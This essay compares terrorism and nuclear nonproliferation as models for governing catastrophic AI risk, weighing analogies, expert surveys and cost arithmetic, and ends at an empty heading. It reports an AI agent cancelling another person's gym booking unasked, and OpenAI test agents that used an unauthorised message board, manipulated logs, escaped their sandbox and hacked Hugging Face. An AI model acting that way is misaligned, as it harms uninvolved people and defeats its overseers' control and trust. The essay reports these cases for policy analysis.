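# Terrorism and Nonproliferation as Models for Governing Catastrophic AI Risk

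## What is compared, and what a comparison can show

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence contributes to mass death or comparable damage to society. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so people deciding how seriously to take the risk, and who should manage it, often reason from dangers that governments already know, such as terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. Officials, researchers and AI executives have drawn on both to argue that heads of government should give AI sustained attention, and to propose agencies, treaties and controls for it. Critics answer that AI is too unlike a bomb or a terrorist cell for the same lessons to apply. Some of this disagreement is about AI itself, but much of it arises because people use the same words for different comparisons.

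### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse means using an AI system to do harm on purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this malicious use and defines it by the intention to cause harm. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that hackers had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. It thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely responsible (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). If Anthropic was right, the hackers were not terrorists in the usual sense, because terrorist organisations are non-state actors, meaning people or groups who act without a state's authority.

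An accident can happen without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues use the broader term "malfunction" for any failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended, with wrong or harmful results. In one case, a person in Australia used an AI agent, a program that takes actions by itself to reach a goal, to book a place in a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reportedly cancelled another member's reservation to move its user up the waiting list, according to The Indian Express' *'We need to slow down'* (2026). Nobody had told it to cancel the reservation. The damage was one lost place in a class, which the gym could restore.

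Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. The best-known case dates from July 2026. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had given isolated agents without internet access a nearly impossible cybersecurity task. The agents began to communicate on an unauthorised message board, manipulated logs, and finally broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI code and data, to look for clues to beating the test. Denver7's *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat* puts the number of agents in the hundreds and their messages in the thousands. According to OpenAI's "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July, a week after it ended, that its agents had probably carried it out.

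Bengio and colleagues use a stricter standard for loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The July attack does not meet that standard, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the graver scenario: systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply over whether all three will ever hold at once, with some calling the extreme outcomes implausible and others taking human extinction seriously. The review's judgement that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities rests on evidence published before December 2025, which does not cover the July attack. The attack does not overturn that judgement, but it is evidence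 on the other two conditions, because the agents worked around the limits set for them and escaped a test environment that was supposed to be sealed.

The comparison with terrorism fits misuse of AI better than loss of control, because misuse involves a person whom the police can watch, deter or arrest. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly includes intent among the seven dimensions it uses to classify six catastrophic risks, and it treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate entries. Anyone who wants to borrow from counterterrorism needs to specify which of these risks they mean to address.

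### Counterterrorism and nonproliferation

Counterterrorism comprises the laws, agencies and operations that states use to prevent, disrupt and prepare for terrorist attacks. It mainly targets people and their plans. Its tools include surveillance, informants, watchlists, financial sanctions, prosecutions and military raids, along with airport guards and emergency service drills. The Atlantic Council's *The state of terrorism, 25 years after 9/11* records that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly three thousand people and led to an overhaul of American intelligence and homeland security. The news agency IANS (2026) lists the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Counterterrorism Center among the new bodies. Much of counterterrorism depends on detecting plots before they are carried out, which is much harder when the attacker is a loner with a kitchen knife.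 In *25 Years After 9/11. The Next Global Shock Could be Infinitely Worse*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Tim Willasey-Wilsey points out that a chemical or biological attack is extremely hard to carry out, and that this complexity should bring the planning to the attention of the security services.

The nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspections, export controls and informal groups that limit the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It applies mainly to states and materials. Its centre is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) lists other measures around the treaty: zones free of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests, a suppliers' group that restrains trade in nuclear goods, and controls on missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs the safeguards,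 the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. It most closely monitors fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction.

The nonproliferation regime's record is better than its founders' generation expected. President Kennedy thought that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten states that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. Vermeer still calls the results mixed. The nuclear powers keep modernising their stockpiles, and Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up proliferation, though it also produced parts of the later regime.

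### How the comparison arose

Elon Musk wrote in 2014 that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and researchers were soon studying nuclear history for lessons. The comparison reached a wide public in 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the top American laboratories, signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war, according to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026). In the same year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an international body for AI modeled on the IAEA. His suggestion was about institutions, whereas the statement was about priority. A person could sign the statement while believing that none of the rules for nuclear technology would work for software.

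Proposals for governance mechanisms multiplied. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is a national-security plan that adapts nuclear deterrence to AI and adds measures to keep dangerous systems from rogue actors. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was followed within two months by the 25th anniversary of 9/11. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, told NBC that signs of AI systems acting autonomously should be taken as seriously as the intelligence warnings before 9/11 should have been. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) also discussed AI, and Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report* estimates that it did so on about a tenth of its pages.

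Gizmodo found that most of those pages concern terrorists who might use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the same subject and adds that AI will also strengthen the agencies that hunt terrorists. Here AI and terrorism overlap, and no analogy is involved. If an extremist group plans an attack with a chatbot's help, counterterrorism agencies are responsible for stopping it because the attack is terrorism, whether or not AI resembles terrorism. Someone draws an analogy when they apply a lesson from terrorism to a case without terrorists, as Harris did. Public debate at the anniversary mixed the two, and evidence about terrorists using AI can easily be mistaken for evidence that the analogy holds.

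### The form of an argument by analogy

An analogy has a source, the familiar case from which someone reasons, and a target, the new case about which they reason. Written out in full, a policy argument from analogy has four lines:

1. The source has certain features, F.
2. F explains why policy X worked, or failed, in the source.
3. The target has F as well.
4. So X will probably work, or fail, in the target.

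People usually state only the first line and the last. The argument depends most on the second line, a claim about historical cause and effect that a historian may dispute. The third is a claim about the present. A critic can also accept all three premises and point to a disanalogy, a difference between source and target that removes the reason for carrying the conclusion across. Many differences are not disanalogies in this sense. Uranium has a half-life and chatbots do not, for example, but nothing about governance follows from that.

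The philosopher Toby Ord makes an argument of the right form, which Hatz (2025) summarises in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was among the most closely guarded undertakings of its time, yet Soviet spies penetrated it. Ord infers that an AI developer with security as good as that of Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, would still leak its key ideas at a similar rate, so rivals would stay close behind. If the developer put off safety research until just before powerful AI arrived, planning to do it during a secret lead, that lead would be too short.

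Ord's comparison of an army-run desert laboratory with a software company depends on only one similarity, though the two have little else in common. Both have a valuable secret that a few people can carry out of the building, and a capable rival who wants it. That feature explains the leaks of the 1940s, and it holds for AI. Anyone who rejects the comparison has to challenge that explanation. For instance, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to Moscow out of communist conviction, and it is fair to ask whether a rival today could count on such volunteers. This is the right kind of objection to an analogy because historical evidence can strengthen or weaken it.

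An argument can cite many real likenesses between two technologies and still not support its conclusion. Nuclear technology and AI both grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power, and could do harm on a vast scale. Hatz finds authors citing all of these likenesses as grounds for the comparison. But they don't show that international inspectors could check that states keep AI models out of weapons, as they can with uranium, because none of them explains why inspection works. Inspectors succeed with uranium because they can weigh, seal and count it, and because any kilogram taken from the store is missing from it. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers in a file, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Inspection of AI models might still be feasible for some other reason.

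The same argument is stronger for chips than for models. Compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips, which are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, base their case for controlling compute on this. They also note where the argument fails, since chips emit no radiation that a detector could find, and the release of a model's weights has no close nuclear parallel.

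Vermeer turns this reasoning into a set of conditions. AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor may suit nuclear-style governance. AI that is easy to obtain but very dangerous may better fit the model used for genetic engineering, and AI that poses minimal risk may fit the model used for the internet. The question "Is AI like nuclear weapons?" therefore has no single answer, since different AI systems meet different conditions and a system may move from one group to another as it gets cheaper to build.

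Officials under pressure seldom reason so neatly. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked whether historical analogies actually shape decisions. He interviewed senior officials and read newly declassified papers on the American intervention in Vietnam, and he concluded that three analogies could account for the choices made. Officials took Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, as a lesson against appeasement, and Korea as a case for gradual escalation. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was a warning, but the other two analogies overshadowed it. Khong argued that analogies helped officials define the situation, judge the stakes and assess each option's chance of success, dangers and morality. One reviewer thought the evidence was strongest where officials had used analogies to reject options. A poor comparison in AI policy may therefore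 do harm early, by leading officials to rule out a workable measure.

Khong explains the frequent misuse of analogies by psychology. People pick a precedent because it superficially resembles the present, then hold on to it despite contrary evidence. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, suggest that before choosing a precedent, officials write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, and then list likenesses and differences. One of their cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a virus that doctors thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and the Ford administration set out to vaccinate the entire country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came. The case resembled 1918 in the family of the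 virus and in its young victim at an army camp, but there was no sign of the sustained spread that had made 1918 a catastrophe, and officials could have stockpiled the vaccine while they waited for one.

Even a well-chosen precedent may not settle what to do. Gural's *Is This Another Munich?* notes that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy's advisers invoked Pearl Harbor both as a warning that the Soviet Union might strike by surprise and as a reason for the United States not to strike first. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* goes further, arguing that reasoning by analogy is itself flawed and has the same weaknesses whether someone is choosing a restaurant or deciding on an invasion. That objection is too broad, because people who refuse every analogy still have to predict what a new agency or treaty would do, and most of the evidence they have is experience with old ones. The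 objection does apply to analogies whose second line is missing.

### What the nuclear comparison has been used for

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 studies in the fullest survey of the nuclear comparison. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and whose main purpose was insight into AI risk or governance. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or argued for extending existing law to military uses of AI.

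The 43 fall into four problem areas. Some examine the early years of a transformative technology, such as the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed. Others deal with international security and the rivalry between great powers. A third group looks for models of international institutions and agreements, and the IAEA is both the favourite and the most criticised. The fourth group, among the newest, concerns domestic safety regulation and draws on how nuclear power stations handle licensing, liability for accidents and the reporting of near misses. Hatz remarks that there is no single nuclear analogy, and the fourth group supports her point because it has nothing to do with stopping the spread of weapons.

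Her main finding is a response to critics who say that AI and nuclear weapons differ too much. She argues that much of this literature uses the comparison in ways that do not require the two to be closely alike. One use is to supply concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race in a model that showed how investment in safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The comparison also supplies cautionary lessons. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. They conclude that rivals will not think an AI proposal fair if it locks in one nation's lead. Finally, the comparison makes bold options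 respectable, because statesmen once seriously discussed handing the most powerful technology of their day to an international body, and researchers can now propose something similar for AI without seeming naive.

Hatz is right about concepts and bold options, because neither is a claim about what will work. A concept borrowed from deterrence theory is a hypothesis about AI that still needs testing, and a precedent for discussing a radical plan is not evidence that the plan would succeed. Cautionary lessons are a harder case. When a nuclear success looks unlikely to transfer because AI is different, the lesson is that difference, so no likeness is necessary. The lesson from the Baruch Plan, however, is an ordinary argument by analogy. It holds for AI only if today's rivals would see a locked-in lead as Moscow did in 1946, and if that perception caused the plan to fail. Zaidi and Dafoe, also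 in the review, name several other causes, including the onset of the Cold War, excessive secrecy and domestic politics.

The review includes only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and made a recommendation, so most of their authors will have thought there were lessons to draw. This makes the review better evidence of how the comparison has been used than of whether those uses were good. It also covers only work in English, which leaves out whatever Chinese or Russian scholars have written in their own languages about technologies and treaties that their governments helped to shape. The August 2025 version predates the incidents of the following summer.

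The historical record has two further limits. Ord observes that the past offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe that the nuclear age happened only once, so any lesson from it rests on a sample of one. Hatz covers a single source domain and does not discuss terrorism, but the missing counterfactual is as much of a problem for counterterrorism. The Center Square reports that Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, credits the reforms after 9/11 with helping to prevent another attack of that magnitude. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman told the same committee in May 2026 that the reforms were necessary and consequential, but in *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* he warned against taking a quarter of a century without a second catastrophic attack as proof that the security apparatus is infallible. The absence of such an attack is compatible with good reforms,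 weaker enemies and luck, and we cannot observe the same period without the reforms to tell how much each contributed.

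## Whether AI risk merits the attention given to terrorism

Nobody can say for certain which of the reforms after 9/11 worked, but they do show how much attention a government can give to one danger when its leaders choose to. President Bush received a daily list of reported plots, which officials called the threat matrix. Some of those who compare AI with terrorism want presidents to follow AI risk in much the same way. Set out in full, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

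1. AI could do at least as much harm as terrorism.
2. The probability of such harm is not negligible.
3. Government action can lower the risk.
4. That action needs continuous involvement from the top, because agencies and companies will not coordinate without it.
5. So AI risk merits the kind of attention that leaders give to terrorism.

People who argue that AI risk merits the attention given to terrorism often merge three claims: that the risk is as large, that it deserves as much money, and that it deserves as much of leaders' time. The size of a risk is its probability multiplied by the loss. How much money it deserves depends on how much of the risk that money would remove, and whether it deserves a president's time depends on whether anyone more junior could make the decisions. Heart disease kills roughly 700,000 Americans a year, but doctors and health agencies can treat it without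 the president's involvement. A hostage crisis may endanger only a few dozen people and still take up a president's week, because only the president can order a rescue.

### Terrorism as a yardstick

The comparison assumes that governments give terrorism about the right amount of attention. Several scholars think they give it far too much. If those scholars are right, giving AI risk the same attention would be a mistake, however dangerous AI is.

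Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) argues that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Sunstein cited an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which probability affected people's choices much less when they faced a painful electric shock than when they faced a loss of money. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. Sunstein thought that terrorism resembles the shock, so voters demand more protection than the danger warrants and politicians supply it.

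AI may provoke the same reaction. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, says in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* (Broad and Metz, 2026) that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. He says AI causes great concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it. He compares this to travellers who think flying is more dangerous than driving. Accident statistics show that those travellers are wrong, but there are no such statistics for AI catastrophes, so Hammitt's point explains why people worry without showing that they worry too much. People can also worry too little. The economist Howard Kunreuther found that many householders in places prone to floods and earthquakes bought no insurance because they treated a small chance as zero.

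The most famous case of government officials setting probability aside gave Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) its title. Suskind reports that in November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty in deciding how to respond. This was a sensible reason to investigate the scientists, since the burden of an inquiry is tiny compared with the damage from a nuclear explosion.

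Cheney's rule gives no guidance once several threats qualify. A threat with a 1% chance and one with a 60% chance both count as certain, so an official with money to address only one has no way to choose. The problem is worse when two threats call for opposite responses, as can easily happen with AI. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the Pentagon holds that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. Suppose there is a 1% chance that rapid development ends in loss of control, and a 1% chance that slower development hands China a decisive military lead. If both count as certain, the United States must slow down and speed up at once. To choose, officials have to compare the odds and the losses, which Cheney's rule lets them skip.

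In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart compared the costs and benefits of counterterrorism. They estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before 9/11, and assumed that the extra spending reduced the risk by 45%. The car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010 might have done about $100 million of damage. The extra spending would pay for itself against attacks of that size only if there would be at least 1,667 of them a year without it, or more than four a day.

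The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. Mueller and Stewart put the loss from an attack like 9/11 at about $200 billion, and at that figure the same spending breaks even at a rate of roughly five such attacks every six years. If a nuclear explosion in a city cost $5 trillion, a yearly chance of about 3% would be enough. A defender of the spending can therefore accept their arithmetic and reply that the money was meant for the worst case. Most arguments about AI risk also depend on the worst case, and they are just as sensitive to its assumed size.

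In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller compared two measures against hijacking. Reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life they were expected to save, and armed air marshals cost about $180 million. Regulators usually considered $1–10 million per life reasonable. Even when a threat is large, each measure against it has to be justified by its own costs and benefits.

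### Whether the harm could be as great

The first premise is the easiest to defend, although it depends on the kind of terrorism being compared. In most years terrorists kill few people in the United States. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), as Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in March that the country had at least three Islamist attacks in 2025 and that police had disrupted at least 15 plotters. After 9/11, leaders most feared a nuclear or biological attack. AI could do at least as much harm, if only because it could help a terrorist group carry out such an attack.

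Counting AI-assisted terrorist attacks as both terrorism and AI risk counts the same deaths twice. If a group would have released a pathogen without AI, its victims should count only toward terrorism. AI adds only the attacks that would have failed or never started without it. Accidents and loss of control also count toward AI risk, because counterterrorism does not deal with them.

The premise does not require human extinction either. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, by two writers who have long questioned apocalyptic claims about the environment, complains that the AI debate is preoccupied with extinction. It discusses a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads, even though such a war might kill hundreds of millions of people. The essay reasonably concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. A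 catastrophe a thousand times smaller would still be far worse than 9/11.

### How likely experts think it is

The most detailed estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a group at MIT and the University of Queensland. The group surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and then assuming that both would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

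Assuming business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The average estimate was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks that use AI, and 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that covers misuse, accidents and systems pursuing goals of their own. Assuming practical efforts to reduce the risks, both averages fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

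These figures are startlingly high partly because of how catastrophe was defined. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. 9/11 would have qualified on Mueller and Stewart's estimate of its cost. Regulators sometimes value a life at $10 million, which would put a million deaths at $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. One expert who answered 20% might therefore have meant a very expensive cyberattack, and another a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that some experts may have thought mainly about money. They also warn against adding up the 24 figures, because the risks overlap and nobody asked the panel for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

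The estimates may also depend on who answered the survey. Of the 826 invited people whose responses the researchers could track, 163 completed it. Others nominated themselves or came through professional networks. Each expert rated only risks within their own field, where concern is probably greatest, so some risks were rated by as few as 34 people. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but for catastrophes that would kill about 800 million people. Those events differ so much from the ones this panel rated that we cannot tell how much of the gap is due to the forecasters. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which would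 allow a true figure of 2% where the panel gave 20%.

They add that many systems of risk management would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. TechTarget quotes an AI executive, Russell Twilligear, who thinks regulators of aviation, nuclear power or medicines would react very aggressively to such numbers. But those regulators mostly work from accident records, engineering tests and clinical trials. The Delphi figures are averages of personal judgement, and Saeri and colleagues themselves describe them as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The figures are good evidence that informed people are worried, but much weaker evidence of how worried we should be.

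Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put similar questions to 111 people who work on national security, 87% of whom had served in the American government. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave a lower figure, typically between 1% and 5%, and a majority put the chance of extinction below 1%. Most respondents evidently think AI could escape human control without killing millions.

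Tkeshelashvili and colleagues disclose that they drew their sample from professional contacts and those contacts' suggestions, and that the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence, supported the survey. The report's foreword is less careful in stating that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would personally accept. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a number for both, or about 34 people, less than a third of the sample. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

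Even the lower estimates would be enough to establish the second premise if they are roughly right. A 1% chance of 10 million deaths by 2050 equals roughly 4,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, more than 9/11 caused. Sceptics mostly argue that there is no good reason to believe such estimates.

### The sceptics

In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026) accuses AI companies of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as more likely or more severe than the evidence supports. He recommends listening to the spy agencies instead because, in his reading, they think AI simply magnifies existing threats. His main evidence is the intelligence community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment. He quotes three passages on the dangers of AI, says the assessment contains no others, and points out that none mentions extinction or superintelligence.

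Klippenstein is right about extinction, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) partly supports the rest of his reading. AI is far more prominent in the assessment than it was in 2024 or 2025, but the agencies treat it mainly as a force that shapes other threats. However, two of Klippenstein's three passages concern keeping humans in control of machines and reducing the risks of AI autonomy, and neither is a case of AI shaping another threat. Gabbard was blunter when she presented the assessment, speaking of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Klippenstein's other official source, the Department of Homeland Security's list of AI problems, dates from September 2024, and the 2026 assessment came out four months before the attack on Hugging Face. A danger's absence from an official list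 is weak evidence against it, particularly when the danger is new.

If AI only magnified older threats, the first two premises could still be true. A tool that made a biological attack ten times more likely would be a magnifier, and it would deserve attention. But AI's role as a magnifier would affect who should be in charge, since the work could go to the agencies that already deal with biological weapons or computer crime.

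Klippenstein also reports that in 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of stirring up fear so that regulation would leave a few companies in control of AI. Klippenstein observes that LeCun had interests too, because he championed open-weight models, which anyone can download, and a licensing law would hit those hardest. Both sides stood to gain from being believed, so we can't judge from their motives which was right.

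A more specific objection, made in an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, is that every prominent incident of AI misbehaviour has happened in training or testing, where developers deliberately push systems to their limits. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had been through training that rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI had then confined them badly and switched off safeguards that protect its commercial products. The essay compares such episodes to test flights, which are supposed to reveal weaknesses before passengers board. These unusual conditions are a good reason not to infer that the chatbot on someone's phone is about to do the same. But a test flight can still cause a real accident, and the agents broke into a real company that had no part in the test. The essay accepts the danger of misuse, which it says the debate neglects.

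Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that he worries far more about a virus escaping and killing millions than about an AI doing so. He may well be right. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at one in 30 over the next century. But even if pandemics are the greater danger, AI could still deserve as much attention as terrorism. The two dangers also overlap, since one of the main fears about AI is that it will help someone make such a virus.

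### The break-even calculation

The third premise, that government action can lower the risk, is hard to judge in general but easier to judge for a specific proposal with a stated cost. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes expanding a small office in the Department of Commerce into a centre that would test advanced AI and warn the president about it. The centre would cost $67–155 million a year, compared with the office's budget of about $10 million a year in mid-2025.

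Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss L and that its probability in any one year is p. A measure that removes a share r of the risk then prevents, on average, a loss of p × r × L each year. It breaks even when this equals its yearly cost C, which gives

p = C / (r × L).

This p is the break-even probability, above which the measure is worth its cost. If the loss is $1 trillion and a centre removes 10% of the risk, r × L is $100 billion. The break-even probability is then 0.067% a year (one in 1,500) at the lower cost and 0.155% (one in 650) at the higher one. Dividing either the loss or the reduction in risk by ten multiplies these probabilities by ten.

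| Loss from the catastrophe | Break-even probability per year if the centre removes 10% of the risk | Break-even probability per year if it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.067–0.155% | 0.67–1.55% |
| $100 billion | 0.67–1.55% | 6.7–15.5% |

The table leaves out $155–275 million in set-up costs. The memo proposes that Congress initially authorise the centre for five years. Spread over that period, the set-up costs add $31–55 million a year, which raises the lowest range to about 0.1–0.2%.

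The Delphi panel's expert estimate of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks over five years is about 4.6% a year if the risk is spread evenly. The panel's definition of catastrophe starts at $100 billion, so the bottom row is the cautious one to use. The centre easily passes if it removes 10% of the risk but fails if it removes only 1%. If the panel's estimate is ten times too high, the centre passes only with a loss nearer $1 trillion and a 10% reduction. A cheap measure can be justified even if catastrophe is unlikely, so someone who thinks the experts badly overestimate the danger could still support the centre.

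The answer then depends on r, which nobody has measured. The Delphi panel thought that practical efforts would cut the chance of AI weapons and cyberattacks causing a catastrophe from 21% to 12%, or by about 43%. That estimate covers everything governments and companies might sensibly do, and each expert had to imagine what this would include. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work. A single testing centre would achieve only part of that reduction, perhaps a small part, because it would at first depend on developers' voluntary cooperation.

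A measure can also add to the risk. The memo acknowledges that if the centre held copies of companies' model weights, foreign spies would have another place to steal them from, so it proposes an expensive, isolated computing facility. A licensing law might make misuse harder but concentrate AI in fewer hands, and the Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe through concentrated power at 18% under business as usual. If a measure added more risk than it removed, r would be negative, and no probability of disaster could justify the measure.

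Costly measures are much harder to justify. After 9/11, the United States added $75 billion a year for homeland security. If an AI catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in losses and spending that much on AI would reduce the risk by 10%, the spending would be justified only if the probability of catastrophe were at least 75% a year. But $1 trillion is arguably far too low for mass death. Ten million deaths valued at $10 million each would be a loss of $100 trillion, which lowers the break-even probability to 0.75% a year, or about 17% by 2050. Most of the security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed put the probability well below that. Their estimates would justify a good deal of spending on AI, but hardly a budget as large as counterterrorism's.

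### Leaders' time

The formula can't be used to assess the fourth premise because a president's attention has no market price. The obvious objection to the premise is that governments manage some very dangerous technologies without presidential attention. American regulators can ground an airliner or withdraw a drug under powers Congress gave them, and presidents seldom hear about it.

The best reason for involving the president is that the United States has no AI regulator with comparable powers. Saeri and colleagues describe a collective action problem among companies. A developer that slows down to make its systems safer loses ground to competitors, while everyone shares the benefit. Companies cannot easily solve this problem themselves, and a testing office without legal powers cannot solve it for them. If the competitor is in another country, only governments can negotiate. Within government,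 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found a shared view that no process exists for turning a warning sign of loss of control into a decision. Asked where defences against AI threats fall short, 59% of their respondents chose speed of response and 38% chose coordination between government and industry.

These are good arguments for involving a president in creating an agency, settling disputes between departments and dealing with foreign leaders, but weaker arguments for continuous involvement. Once an agency has legal powers and a director whom the White House will listen to, much of the work becomes routine. Under the Federation of American Scientists memo, the centre's director could contribute to the President's Daily Brief when a threat was critical or imminent, and send urgent warnings through channels like those for terrorism. This would give the director access in an emergency without requiring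 the president to deal with AI every morning.

Without any standing arrangement, a risk tends to get attention when something alarming happens. TechTarget reports that President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for early government access to advanced models after reports that one of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. The order shows that a president can act on AI without daily briefings, but that he may have to be alarmed first.

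Constant attention to threats can distort judgement. George Tenet, who ran the CIA after 9/11, wrote in his memoir *At the Center of the Storm* (2007) that anyone who believed even half of what was in the threat matrix could drive themselves crazy. Leaders who spend the morning on unconfirmed reports of disaster have less time for harm that is already happening, such as the tens of thousands of fentanyl deaths a year that Gabbard described to the same Senate committee.

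A briefing modelled on the threat matrix would also favour dangers that involve an attacker or a sudden event. TechTarget similarly complains that AI policy responds quickly to cyberattacks and misuse, because they fit existing security institutions, but slowly to lost jobs or concentrated power. The Delphi panel gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of reaching catastrophic levels by 2030 even with practical efforts to prevent it. That is almost the same as for weapons and cyberattacks, but inequality and unemployment involve no plot that could be reported to the president.

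## Forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism and how they fared

The plots on President Bush's daily list frightened officials so much because any of them might have involved a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. Experts outside the White House shared the fear, and several made numerical forecasts of such an attack by dates that have now passed. How those forecasts turned out, and why, matters because current warnings about AI often describe the same kind of attack, with a chatbot supplying the expertise that terrorists lack.

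### What the experts expected

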